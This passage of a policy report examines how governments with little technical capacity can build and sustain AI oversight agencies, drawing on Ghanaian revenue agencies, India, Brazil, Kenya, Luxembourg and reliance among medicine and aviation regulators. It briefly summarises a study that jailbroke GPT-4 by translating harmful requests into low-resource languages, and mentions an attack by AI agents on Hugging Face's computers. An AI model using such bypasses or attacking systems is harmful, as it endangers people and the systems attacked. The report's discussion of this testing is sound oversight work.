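The evidence for the final step, from partisan appointments to weaker staff norms, is mixed. The Ghana Revenue Authority fits it well. It is one of the best-paying institutions in the country, but morale is low and promotion seems to depend on having "a godfather". By contrast, Abdulai found that the finance ministry had kept a good working culture despite relatively low pay, much as McDonnell had found in its research division. Even so, the roads ministry spent almost 23 times its approved budget in 2016. The finance ministry's staff knew how to control spending, but politicians bypassed them.

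The central bank had the same trouble with failing commercial banks. Its supervisors told Abdulai that their work ended when they handed in a report, and that the finance minister and the president decided whether to act. An AI agency could decline in this way even if its tests stayed as good as before, because ministries would keep buying products in which its engineers had found dangerous faults.

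Turnover can also help. After the opposition won the 2016 election, new leaders at the central bank revoked the licences of nine insolvent local banks that the previous government had been unwilling to close. The International Monetary Fund had made a stricter review of bank loans a condition of its lending, so the new leaders do not deserve all the credit. But they probably found it easier to close banks whose owners had ties to the other party.

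### Recovery and its limits

Strauss thinks that most attempts to create effective agencies fail, that keeping a good one going is harder than creating it, and that reviving one in decline may be hardest. But Uganda's revenue authority recovered after 2004, and Nigeria's medicines regulator kept working after Akunyili left.

Ghana's recovery in 2001 drew on experienced staff who had stayed through a decade of erratic results. Kufuor's government put Janet Opoku-Akyeampong, who had worked with the revenue agencies for more than thirty years, in charge of the main tax service, where she set up a unit for the 350 largest taxpayers. The government also restored the revenue share that the tax agencies had lost in 1993. It had unusual public goodwill and an incentive to please foreign lenders, who were considering debt relief. The role of experienced staff gives some support to McDonnell's emphasis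 on the team rather than the ruler.

The salt service survived a more complete change of patron. After the Nationalists revived it in 1928, it accepted their political appointees at the top, and they mostly left its daily work alone. It weakened during the war with Japan, which broke out in 1937. It lost many of its most productive salt works, inflation rose out of control, and it expanded fourfold with few checks on whom it recruited. Strauss writes that political interference was not what finally weakened it.

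If a service grows fourfold and nobody leaves, three-quarters of the staff are newcomers, who will mostly learn from one another rather than from the original staff. If an agency of twelve loses three people in a year and grows to fifteen, it has six newcomers, or 40%, and each can work beside someone with experience. A scandal involving AI could easily lead a government to suddenly double or triple its agency's budget. The agency would do better to spread the hiring over several years, even at the risk that a later minister takes back the unspent money.

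### Preparing for the next director

When Opoku-Akyeampong retired in March 2005, her successor came from the Cocoa Board, where he had spent sixteen years. He had never worked in a revenue agency, and performance began to fall that year. But the finance minister had just left and lenders were easing their pressure, so it is hard to say how much the appointment mattered, or whether promoting from within would have prevented the decline. Opoku-Akyeampong was also a close relative of the president, and a deputy with the same experience but no such tie might have struggled too.

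An agency can prepare a deputy for both parts of the job. If only the director meets the finance minister, the deputy will take over the tests without a relationship with the minister. Taking the deputy to those meetings costs nothing. The law could prevent the Ghanaian practice of leaving a head in an acting position by limiting acting appointments to six months, after which the board would choose a permanent head from the senior staff. This would help only if the government did not control the board.

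Support from several groups lasts longer than support from one politician. Both main parties in Ghana protect the Cocoa Board because cocoa earns foreign exchange and they want the votes of the more than 800,000 households that grow it. Electoral competition, which badly harmed the finance ministry, has helped the board. An AI agency is unlikely to have that many supporters. But if many people came to rely on its annual tests of health chatbots, they would complain if the tests stopped.

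Professional contacts abroad help in a different way, by bringing in outside support. Botchwey and Agama stayed long enough to earn the trust of lenders, who gave their institutions money and technical help. But foreign pressure had limits. When the IMF asked Ghana to end central bank lending to the government, a bipartisan parliamentary committee refused, and by 2018 the IMF accepted that the change was not politically feasible. Testers in London or Singapore could help a small agency check its methods and vouch for its director, but they could not make a health minister act on the results.

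Legal duties have a similar weakness. A 2002 law barred the Bank of Ghana from taking instructions from the government and capped lending to the government by the central bank and other banks at 10% of the year's revenue. For three years before 2008, the central bank financed none of the deficit. In 2008, under the same law, its financing equalled 38.7% of the previous year's tax revenue. The law did not stop a government that badly wanted the money, but it gave critics a specific limit to hold the government to. A duty to publish the chatbot results by a fixed date each year would do the same for an AI agency. A vague duty to promote safe AI would be much less useful because breaches would be much harder to identify.

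### Does it take an authoritarian government?

Abdulai concludes that pockets of effectiveness can arise in different political systems but are more likely to last where power is concentrated. Rwanda, where a small elite governs with little opposition, seems to confirm this. Strauss finds it remarkable that Rwanda's economic agencies can learn from mistakes rather than punish them. This evidence does not establish that effective agencies need an authoritarian ruler.

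Ghana's record is evidence against that. Most of its governments in the 1970s were military, and they produced the worst results, because soldiers who feared the next coup planned no further ahead than nervous politicians do. Kwame Nkrumah, the first president, took over the budget, pushed out a finance minister who objected and stopped listening to his economic adviser, the future Nobel laureate Arthur Lewis. Tax collection was best under an elected government that faced serious opposition. Uganda's experience also supports Hickey's caution that concentrated power does not guarantee success.

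These governments are also hard to classify. Abdulai attributes the decline under Nkrumah to power dispersing as regional parties and rival elites grew stronger. But Nkrumah was also taking more legal authority for himself, including the right to decide how much his government borrowed from the central bank, and another researcher could reasonably call that concentration. When a case can be classified either way, researchers may be tempted to classify it by its outcome, which makes the theory look stronger than it is.

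The 1980s are also an imperfect test, because Ghana was recovering from an economic collapse and lenders gave its economic agencies a great deal of help. Tax collection improved partly because people feared a committee that investigated and punished evaders. A government that tolerates opposition could not and should not copy all of this. Keeping competent directors in office for long terms is easier to copy, and Kenya did so under Kibaki while holding competitive elections.

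Abdulai also thinks building a few good agencies makes more sense where power is dispersed, although they are harder to sustain there. Rulers who may lose the next election will not spend years reforming the entire civil service, and building one capable agency demands less of them.

### AI institutes after three years

The British and American AI institutes both date from November 2023, so they cannot meet Roll's standard before late 2028 or Leonard's before late 2033. Both have survived a change of government, and the British institute has worked under three prime ministers.

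Three good years are weak evidence that an agency will stay effective. At the end of 2003, Ghana's economic team had also had three good years, and an observer could fairly have called it a success, but its finance minister was gone little more than a year later. Every spell in the Ghanaian table lasted at least three years, so at that point nobody could have told the short spells from the long ones by their results alone.

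AISI is only now going through its first real succession, with Irving gone and Leung no longer full-time. Because it uses fixed contracts, it will also bring in many people who never worked with either of them. Nobody can yet tell whether these recruits will learn the founders' habits, or whether they will come for early access to models and leave if a developer withdraws it. CAISI first needs a permanent director. There is also little public evidence of how either institute would behave if it had to publish a finding that seriously embarrassed its own government.

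## What have governments with thin technical capacity built so far?

India, Brazil and Kenya have taken different routes to overseeing AI with few specialists in government. Luxembourg is a useful fourth case. It is one of the richest countries in the world but has only about 700,000 people, and the EU's AI Act requires it to name and staff national authorities just as Germany must.

| Country | Arrangement at the end of 2026 | Legal basis | Power over companies |
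|---|---|---|---|
| India | A safety institute spread over universities and other partners | A spending programme that the cabinet approved in 2024 | None in its published mandate |
| Brazil | Proposed AI duties for the data protection authority | A 2018 data protection law, with an AI bill proposed | Orders and fines where personal data is involved |
| Kenya | Membership of the international network of AI institutes, alongside existing regulators | A 2019 data protection law, with AI policy and law in preparation | Orders and small fines where personal data is involved |
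| Luxembourg | AI duties for the data protection authority and several sector regulators | The AI Act and a national bill | Orders and fines under the AI Act |

### How a copied institution fails

*Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, examines why public organisations in poor countries often stay weak through decades of reform. It argues that governments often copy the form of a successful institution without its function. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, a term from biology, where a harmless snake may be safer because it looks venomous. A government can copy a statute, an organisation chart and a website within months. If donors and foreign partners judge the new body by these, it wins money and approval before it has done any work. Its leaders then have little reason to take on the harder and riskier job of making it effective,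 so the imitation can last for decades.

An AI oversight institute can sign declarations and send delegates to summits without testing any models, so these activities are weak evidence that it does its job. Better evidence is a finding it has produced and a change that a company or ministry made as a result.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving an organisation more responsibility than it can yet handle. Suppose a new inspectorate has ten staff and must supervise every bank, hospital and school that uses AI. The inspectors can't visit them all, so they begin signing off systems they haven't examined. Some firms, with a lot to lose, will also offer favours for a quick signature. Once the staff regard this as normal, the written rules remain but nobody follows them. The inspectorate may end up weaker than if it had started by supervising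 only twenty hospitals.

The load therefore includes pressure as well as the number of cases. The three researchers advise governments to start with a problem that people in the country already recognise, try something small, and add duties as the organisation shows it can handle them.

Both ideas are easier to apply after a failure than before one. Every new institute, including Britain's, has more formal structure than working capacity in its first year, so the gap matters only if it persists.

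### India's institute has projects but an unclear centre

India's electronics and IT ministry told the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the country has the world's second-largest pool of highly skilled AI, machine learning and data workers (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). The government plans to use some of them where they already work, through a small hub that assigns research to universities, companies and other partners. The government's IndiaAI Mission is incubating the hub.

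In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to apply as partners. Each partner would set up an institute "cell", and the hub would assign each cell's work and could change it later. The mandate covers tools and benchmarks for measuring risk, guidelines suited to India, training, and preparation for more advanced systems. It does not include the power to demand information from companies or punish them.

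The ministry had already chosen eight projects for the Mission's safety programme. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying how to remove part of what a model has learned, and a technical institute in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems. A civic group is building a toolkit that lets people affected by an algorithm help audit it. Three of the eight projects include the telecoms department's engineering centre, so their tools have at least one possible user in government.

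Officials have described the institute inconsistently. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced in January 2025 that the mission would incubate it. The call for partners that May described it as established, and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said it was already working. But ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported that a junior minister told parliament in July that it "is being established". In October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said there were 13 projects and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

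Most likely, the projects are real but the central body has no settled legal form. This matters because somebody has to appoint a director, sign agreements with developers and tell a ministry what the research means for its contracts. When the ministry described the institute to the committee, it gave no staff numbers and no separate budget.

The nearest budget figure is for the Mission's whole "Safe & Trusted AI" programme, which gets ₹204.6 million (a little over $2 million) over five years. That is 0.2% of the Mission's planned spending and a fifth of what the Mission sets aside for overheads and contingencies. It averages roughly $450,000 a year, while Britain's institute has more than 150 times as much. The programme may not receive even this much. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the think tank Takshashila Institution, shows that the government cut the Mission's 2025–26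 allocation from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and budgeted ₹10 billion for the following year. The Mission spent only ₹192 million in 2024–25. Together, the amounts for these three years come to about 18% of the planned five-year total.

The published mandate makes the institute responsible for protecting Indians "from any harm from the use of AI". The Mission has identified 762 uses of AI across 62 ministries. If the safety programme spent its whole five-year budget testing each one once, it would have about $3,000 per test and nothing for research. The institute has no enforcement work, but its resources are still far too small for its stated purpose.

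India's arrangement differs from Britain's, where AISI employs its own large technical team in one organisation. India's avoids slow government hiring, and if the hub closed, the universities would still employ the researchers. McDonnell's argument for concentrating skilled staff is only a partial objection, because a researcher in a good university laboratory has capable colleagues. Its weakness is that academics are usually promoted for publishing papers, whether or not officials use them. A hub needs a few experts of its own who can set a practical question, insist on a deadline and judge the answer.

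Some evidence suggests that the research has not yet produced usable tests. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which runs one of the first eight projects, said in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". In February Abhishek Singh, who then helped lead the Mission, had complained more narrowly that India lacked benchmarks for how models perform in its 22 official languages. A published benchmark for even five of those languages would be better evidence that the institute is working than another announcement.

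### Brazil would build on a regulator that already acts

Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) has already made a large AI developer change its plans. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI models, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it didn't comply. Meta complied, and at the end of August the ANPD let it resume after it agreed to tell users what it was doing and give them an easier way to refuse.

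This result is evidence that the ANPD functions as a regulator and doesn't only look like one, but it required more legal than technical skill. Officials could judge Meta's policy by comparing it with the data protection law, without testing a model. The ANPD would need doctors and engineers to find out whether a hospital's software misses cancers in some patients.

A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would make the ANPD coordinator of a national system for AI regulation. Banking, health and other sector regulators would keep responsibility for their fields, while the ANPD would set common rules and cover areas without a regulator. Fines could reach 50 million reais, about $9 million, for each violation. Parts of the bill resemble the EU's AI Act, including a ban on some uses and extra duties for high-risk systems. The resemblance is less worrying than it would be if the bill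 relied on a new agency, because the ANPD has operated since 2020 and has used its powers.

Overload is the greater danger. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began as an office under the presidency, relied heavily on staff on loan from other public bodies, and became a legally separate authority only in 2022. In September 2025 the government issued a measure that made it a full regulatory agency with 200 new specialist posts, to be filled by competition. That same month a new law to protect children online put the ANPD in charge of enforcing it against social networks, games and app stores, in addition to enforcing data protection in a country of more than 200 million people.

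Neither the 2025 measure nor the Senate's bill reserves any of the posts for AI. If the agency divided them equally between data protection, children's safety and AI, it would have about 67 people for each, many of them lawyers. That would be a respectable number if the agency could fill the posts with suitable people. Complaints about children's safety will probably also be more urgent and more popular with politicians than a slow technical inspection of a lender's software.

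Brazil could limit the ANPD's workload by phasing in its AI duties. The agency might begin with AI systems that use personal data, where it has experience, and take on other high-risk systems after it has recruited engineers. Leaving banks and hospitals to their own regulators also reduces the ANPD's workload, though each of those regulators will then need someone who understands AI.

### Kenya has joined the network without building an institute

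Ten countries, none of them African, and the European Union agreed in Seoul in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Kenya joined when the network formally began that November. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that the country was still the only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The members have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

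Membership gives Kenyan officials contact with experienced testers, and Kenya has taken part in joint tests, one of which included Swahili. But it has not announced a staff or budget for an AI safety institute of its own. The Communications Authority, which regulates telephone and internet companies, runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out new AI products under supervision. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, welcomes the membership and the sandbox but thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported models independently.

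Kenya can already use its Data Protection Act of 2019, which restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, such as automatically refusing a loan. The data protection commissioner can fine a company up to five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a bank with a turnover of 50 billion shillings, the largest possible fine is 0.01% of turnover. Such a bank may worry more about an order to stop processing data than about the fine.

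Sidney (2026) argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that Kenya, Uganda and Malawi have moved early, with rules on automated decisions that are in several respects more explicit than American ones, but lack the bargaining power to make foreign suppliers comply. He calls this danger "governance without power", and thinks public purchasing, market access and the ability to audit would give these governments more leverage. His argument is a useful reminder that weak states need more than better-written laws, but he gives no example of an African government using such leverage successfully.

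Kenya has not yet created an institute, but the risk of creating an empty one will rise with its new law. A new commissioner with duties like those of the EU's authorities but only a handful of staff would face both problems that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe. The August 2027 election could also interrupt the work, because Thigo's post is in the president's office. Kenya's place in the network would be safer if permanent officials also knew the foreign testers.

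### A rich country with too few people

The EU's AI Act gave every member state until August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. These authorities must have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety standards.

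Luxembourg's government introduced a bill in December 2024 that would give most market surveillance to the CNPD, the national data protection authority. It would leave banks and insurers to their existing regulators and give further duties to bodies that oversee products and the media. Parliament had not passed the bill by the deadline.

Much of the work of overseeing AI does not shrink with a country's population, which makes it difficult for Luxembourg. The EU's AI Office has a staff of about 140. At the same ratio of staff to population, a Luxembourg AI authority would employ about a fifth of one person. But a Luxembourg hospital may buy the same diagnostic software as a German one, and examining it takes as long in either country. If six authorities each wanted three AI specialists, to allow for departures, Luxembourg would need 18. It can afford good salaries, but it has to compete for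 specialists with its own banks and the EU institutions in Luxembourg City.

A small authority with legal powers can still act against a very large company. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its use of personal data. Amazon, which has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, challenged the fine in court. The case provides little evidence about whether the CNPD could test an AI model. Luxembourg also has help that Kenya and Brazil lack, because the EU's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models for the whole Union.

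The AI Act contains a modest protection against authorities that exist only on paper. Every two years, each government must report to the European Commission on its authorities' funding and staff, including whether these are adequate. A government can exaggerate, but others can challenge its written claims.

### Rules are more common than tests

A wider comparison suggests that governments find it easier to create institutions than to examine AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. It rated each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements in 51% of the ratings for laws, coordination and other institutional matters, and in 34% of those for technical safety and evaluation.

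The individual indicators show a similar gap:

| Relatively stable arrangements for | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | 14 |
| Resources, commitment and ability to implement policy | 7 |
| Sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
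| Limiting what deployed systems can do | 5 |

These figures fit the idea that form comes before function, but don't prove it. Testing requires specialists and equipment, so it would probably develop later even in a government that wasn't trying to impress anyone. Public documents also show laws and committees more clearly than skill, so an agency that tests hospital software without publicizing it could receive a low rating.

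The sample also includes few poorer countries. Of the 24, 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three are lower-middle-income or low-income. Those three scored about as well overall as the upper-middle-income countries, though they were weaker on technical testing. Three countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Should a new institute look for local harms or frontier risks?

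Researchers in Africa and India argue that copying the British or American institute would lead poorer countries to test for the wrong things. Research ICT Africa says that international safety discussions focus on the most advanced models and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, says that organisations close to the people using AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

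Language provides the clearest examples. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described how a woman whose waters have broken, a sign of labour, may report it in words that translate literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally may miss an emergency. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for the continent, works on about 50 of them.

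Orembo's deeper objection is that many safety methods depend on strong institutions. A company's transparency report can be useful where journalists will read it, a regulator can follow it up and a court can order compensation, but it may change nothing where these institutions are weak. Her argument explains why copying even a good procedure can fail, and closely matches that of Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock.

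*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, is more cautious. It concludes that the experience of existing institutes "may not be fully replicable" in countries with fewer resources and different risks, though it still sees lessons worth taking from them.

The counterargument is that advanced models reach every country, whether or not its government prepares for them. A criminal can attack a Kenyan bank with a model that nobody in Kenya has bought. Shrivastava, of India's AI mission, argued for proper regulation by citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define safety for the developing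 world.

Orembo also calls the frontier dangers legitimate, so the two sides disagree mainly about what a small institute can add. If Britain has already measured how well a model can break into computer networks, people will rarely learn much from repeating the test in Nairobi. Kenya would gain more from someone who can read the British result and warn the banks. But quite possibly nobody will test a model's medical advice in Luo or Kikuyu if Kenyans don't.

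Independent groups can do some of this work. In February 2026 Aneja's organisation and partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to produce multilingual benchmarks and purchasing guidelines. But such groups cannot make a company act on what they find. At the launch Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, said there is "no penalty of not being safe". A government agency can impose a penalty, and a ministry can do the same by refusing to buy unsafe products.

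Local knowledge can matter for frontier risks too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Guarani. By trying several such languages, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with fewer than 1% in English. Newer models may resist this better, but testing them requires people who speak these languages, and an institute in Africa, India or Brazil could recruit them more easily than one in London.

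## Which oversight work can be shared, borrowed or automated?

Medicines regulators have used one another's work for decades, and the World Health Organization (WHO) helps them do it. On 4 November 2025 Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe's took 18. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), Zambia's regulator used assessments that trusted authorities had already made. Most approvals take longer than these record times, but a small regulator could hardly have checked all the trial data itself that quickly.

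Regulators call this practice reliance. An authority bases its own decision on another authority's assessment but stays responsible for it. WHO (2021) distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which an authority accepts a foreign decision without assessing the product again, usually under a binding law or treaty. A government with only a few AI specialists would gain a great deal if it could rely on foreign tests of AI models.

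### What a relying regulator still has to do

WHO describes four levels of reliance for approving a medicine, and the relying authority does more of the work at each one:

- It checks that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed. WHO requires this check at every level.
- It confirms that the foreign conclusions hold locally. A medicine that keeps well in Sweden may spoil in a hotter climate, and local patients may have other illnesses or take other drugs.
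- It makes a shorter assessment of the company's data, with the foreign report as a guide.
- It shares the assessment with other authorities. One might review how the company makes the drug while another reviews the clinical trials.

The authority itself always has to track side effects, check what pharmacies sell, approve local labels and oversee local manufacturers. WHO estimates that up to one in ten medicines in poorer countries may be substandard or fake, and a foreign approval of the genuine drug gives no protection against a counterfeit. Many countries do this local work badly. Only about 82,000 of the 3.2 million side-effect reports that reached WHO's global database in 2025 came from WHO's African region.

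Reliance also takes skill, because somebody senior has to read the foreign report and see which parts don't apply. WHO warns governments not to use reliance as a reason to cut the regulator's budget. It says reliance costs money at first, because the regulator may need new legal powers and staff training, and may have to do some reviews in parallel with a foreign partner.

The most common practical obstacle to relying on a foreign authority's assessment may be getting the full report. Foreign authorities often publish only part of it because the rest contains trade secrets. The relying authority can ask the manufacturer for the full version or sign a confidentiality agreement with the foreign authority.

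Reliance can also spread errors. If Malawi relies on Zambia, which relied on Britain, a British mistake reaches all three countries. A draft of WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) said authorities should not rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. The final version still recommends relying on the original assessment but allows exceptions.

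### Choosing whom to trust

A regulator that wants to rely on another has to know whether the other is competent. WHO measures this with a benchmarking tool that has about 300 indicators in nine areas, such as laboratory testing and clinical trials, according to the Gates Foundation's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*. It rates regulators from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving, according to GMP Publishing's *WHO*.

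In December 2025, 19 countries were at level 3 or 4. WHO also lists authorities that others can rely on, after evaluating their performance as well as their systems. Including the countries on that list and an interim version of it brings the total to 62, about a third of WHO's members. Ethiopia reached level 3 in 2025, joining eight other African countries, including Nigeria, whose medicines regulator is NAFDAC. Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 (WHO, 2026).

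A WHO rating covers particular products and can lapse. WHO retested South Africa's vaccine regulation and confirmed it at level 3 in August 2026, four years after the country first reached that level, according to the national regulator (SAHPRA, 2026). A good rating also does not transfer responsibility. WHO published an interim list of medical device authorities in July 2026, but it leaves users of the list to decide whether to rely on them.

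AI institutes have no widely accepted equivalent of these levels. A minister in Lusaka has to judge whether a foreign institute's tests are sound from its reputation, which is a poor guide for the same reasons it is with admired central banks. A shared benchmark would help, but one that governments trust may take a long time to build, judging by WHO's programme for strengthening regulators, which began in 1996.

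### Pooling inspectors in African aviation

Groups of African states have set up regional aviation safety bodies to pool inspectors. They did so because an aircraft maintenance inspector can't stand in for an expert on air traffic control, and a country with only a few airlines can seldom afford every kind of specialist.

The best-known success is BAGASOO, which serves seven West African countries. It says its members' safety score has risen from 40% to 63% since 2009 (BusinessDay, 2025). The head of Sierra Leone's aviation authority credited BAGASOO and its member states with helping her country improve on an earlier audit score of about 17% (Aviation & Allied Business, *BAGASOO*). A separate scheme lends inspectors across Africa. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 14 missions by July 2013, and the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC) lists the scheme among its main assistance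 programmes in *Update on the AFI CIS Program* (2025).

These gains are hard to attribute to the regional bodies alone. *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025), a draft report for an EU-funded project, found that aviation safety oversight had improved across Africa over the past decade, during which donors had also paid for many other projects.

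Their study is more useful on what goes wrong. Southern Africa's body had only one expert in most of the fields it covered, so a single resignation could stop the work. Some bodies depended on specialists borrowed from member states, which needed them at home. In Central Africa, six governments were each supposed to pay €100,000, but only two did. West Africa's French-speaking states agreed in 2013 to create an agency that was still not operating in early 2025, though a temporary unit was doing its job. Countries also joined overlapping bodies, and some never put jointly written rules into national law.

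The members of an AI body shared by six countries would face the same temptation not to pay. If all six owed equal shares, only two paid, and the body had no other income, it would have a third of its budget. BAGASOO's governments have approved a one-dollar levy on air tickets, due to start in January 2026 and run for five years, according to *Aviation body to kick off $1 passenger safety levy January 2026* in The Guardian (Nigeria). AI has no equivalent of the air ticket, but the closest option would be a small charge on members' public AI contracts.

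Sharing particular pieces of work is less demanding for governments than running a joint agency. Medicines regulators in southern Africa do this through a scheme called Zazibona, in which they assess a medicine together and each country then makes its own decision. Zazibona has recommended 211 products since 2013, and a similar East African scheme has recommended 158 since 2015. For AI oversight, Kenya and Tanzania could write one set of health questions in Swahili, for example, and each could then test the chatbots its own clinics use.

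### The Emirates hired foreigners and trained nationals

The United Arab Emirates wanted a complete nuclear regulator of its own. It had no nuclear power when it founded the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009. The authority's first director general, William Travers, had been the most senior staff official at the American nuclear regulator. Many of the early technical experts were also foreign, and Emiratis trained alongside them.

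The new authority also used reliance. The Emirates had ordered South Korean reactors, so its reviewers drew on the Korean regulator's assessment of the same design and concentrated on what would differ in the Gulf, such as the warmer seawater that cools the plant. The authority issued its first construction licence in July 2012 and its first operating licence in February 2020. By then, after eleven years, most of its staff were Emirati, but the director general, Christer Viktorsson, was still a foreigner.

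Few governments could copy this directly. The United Arab Emirates could pay international salaries. It had also ordered reactors worth about $20 billion and could not run them without a regulator that foreign suppliers trusted. An AI agency has no such deadline to keep its sponsor interested. Uganda's revenue authority began in much the same way and still declined within a decade.

The handover method is still worth borrowing on a small scale. An agency could hire a foreign expert on a two-year contract and pair them with a named local colleague. The expert would run the first test while the colleague watched, the two would run the second together, and the colleague would run the third while the expert only checked it. Part of the expert's pay could depend on how the third test goes.

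### Can an AI agency rely on foreign tests?

WHO's check that the product is the same is much harder to apply to AI. A tablet has a fixed formula, but a developer can change a chatbot without changing its name. The company that sells it to a hospital may also add its own instructions, connect it to a database or remove a safeguard. Singapore gives medical devices a shorter review if certain foreign regulators have approved them, but only if the approval was for an identical use. By that standard, a foreign test of a general chatbot would be little help to a Zambian hospital judging a product that sorts emergency patients.

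The foreign test can still save work. Suppose the hospital's product runs on a model that Britain's AISI has tested. Zambia's agency could ask the seller to state in writing which model version and settings the product uses, and to report any change. If the version matches, the agency could accept AISI's finding on cyberattacks and spend its own time testing whether the product understands symptoms that patients describe in Bemba.

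Foreign tests are weakest on language. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most assessment takes place in English, although fewer than 20% of the world's people speak it. Translation alone doesn't solve the problem. A widely used American test checks models for bias based on race, religion, disability and several other traits, but not caste, which matters a great deal in India.

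To adapt that test, Indian researchers went through its question templates by hand, changing some, dropping others and writing new ones. Before they could test a model, they also had to pay people to judge whether each template was relevant, translate the templates by machine into seven languages, have human translators check the results and develop new ways to score the answers. This was much less work than creating a test from scratch, but it still required people who knew both India and the method.

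*South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes the same need in farming. Brazil taught several African countries techniques it had developed for its savannah, and in some places these contributed to soil damage and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then modified the techniques to use less water. Borrowing gave them a head start, but they needed their own expertise to fix the problems.

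The international network of AI institutes has begun to test models jointly in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes its members' tests of two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automatic scoring both varied by language, so a country can't assume that an English result holds in its own language. Joint tests give a small institute training and a ready-made method. But the ten languages leave out nearly all of Africa's, and the closed products that many people use are harder to share among institutes than openly available models.

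### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors now work inside two leading AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

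These assessors can see far more than any small government. A poorer country might use their reports to decide whether to trust a developer's general safety claims. It should be more careful than a medicines regulator that relies on a foreign authority, because the companies chose these assessors and agreed on what they would examine. The assessors also have no legal power to order changes. A small agency could ask for the redacted passages under a confidentiality agreement, as medicines regulators do. But an AI company has less reason to agree than a drug company, since it usually doesn't need the agency's approval to sell.

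The three kinds of borrowed evidence have different gaps:

| Evidence | Access to models | What readers may not see | Languages | What the local agency has to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by a foreign institute | Sometimes before release, if the developer agrees | Classified findings and anything the government holds back | Mostly English | A check of the version and settings, then tests of local uses |
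| The network's joint language test | Two openly available models | Details that would help someone misuse a model | Ten | Other languages, and the products people actually use |
| Reports by embedded assessors | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, an agreed scope at OpenAI | Redacted passages | Local languages are not their main purpose | Nearly everything about local use |

Any of these sources can become unavailable. The American institute CAISI reportedly had to pause its public reports in June 2026, and companies can end voluntary arrangements. An agency should therefore keep copies of the tests it relies on and repeat one itself each year so that its staff remember how.

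### What software can take over

AISI released a free program called Inspect in 2024. A tester gives it a set of questions, chooses a model and specifies how to score the answers. Inspect then sends the questions to the model, records every reply and calculates the results. A tester can run the same test on another company's model with a small change, and another institute can repeat it exactly. Using Inspect saves a small agency months of programming, but the agency still has to find the questions and decide which answers are dangerous.

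AI models can do some of that work too. In Anthropic's free tool Petri, released in 2025, one model plays a user and questions the model under test over many turns, while another model scores the conversation. A tester describes a worrying situation in ordinary language and can read the results soon afterwards. An AI agent can also write new questions, look for patterns in the failures and draft a report.

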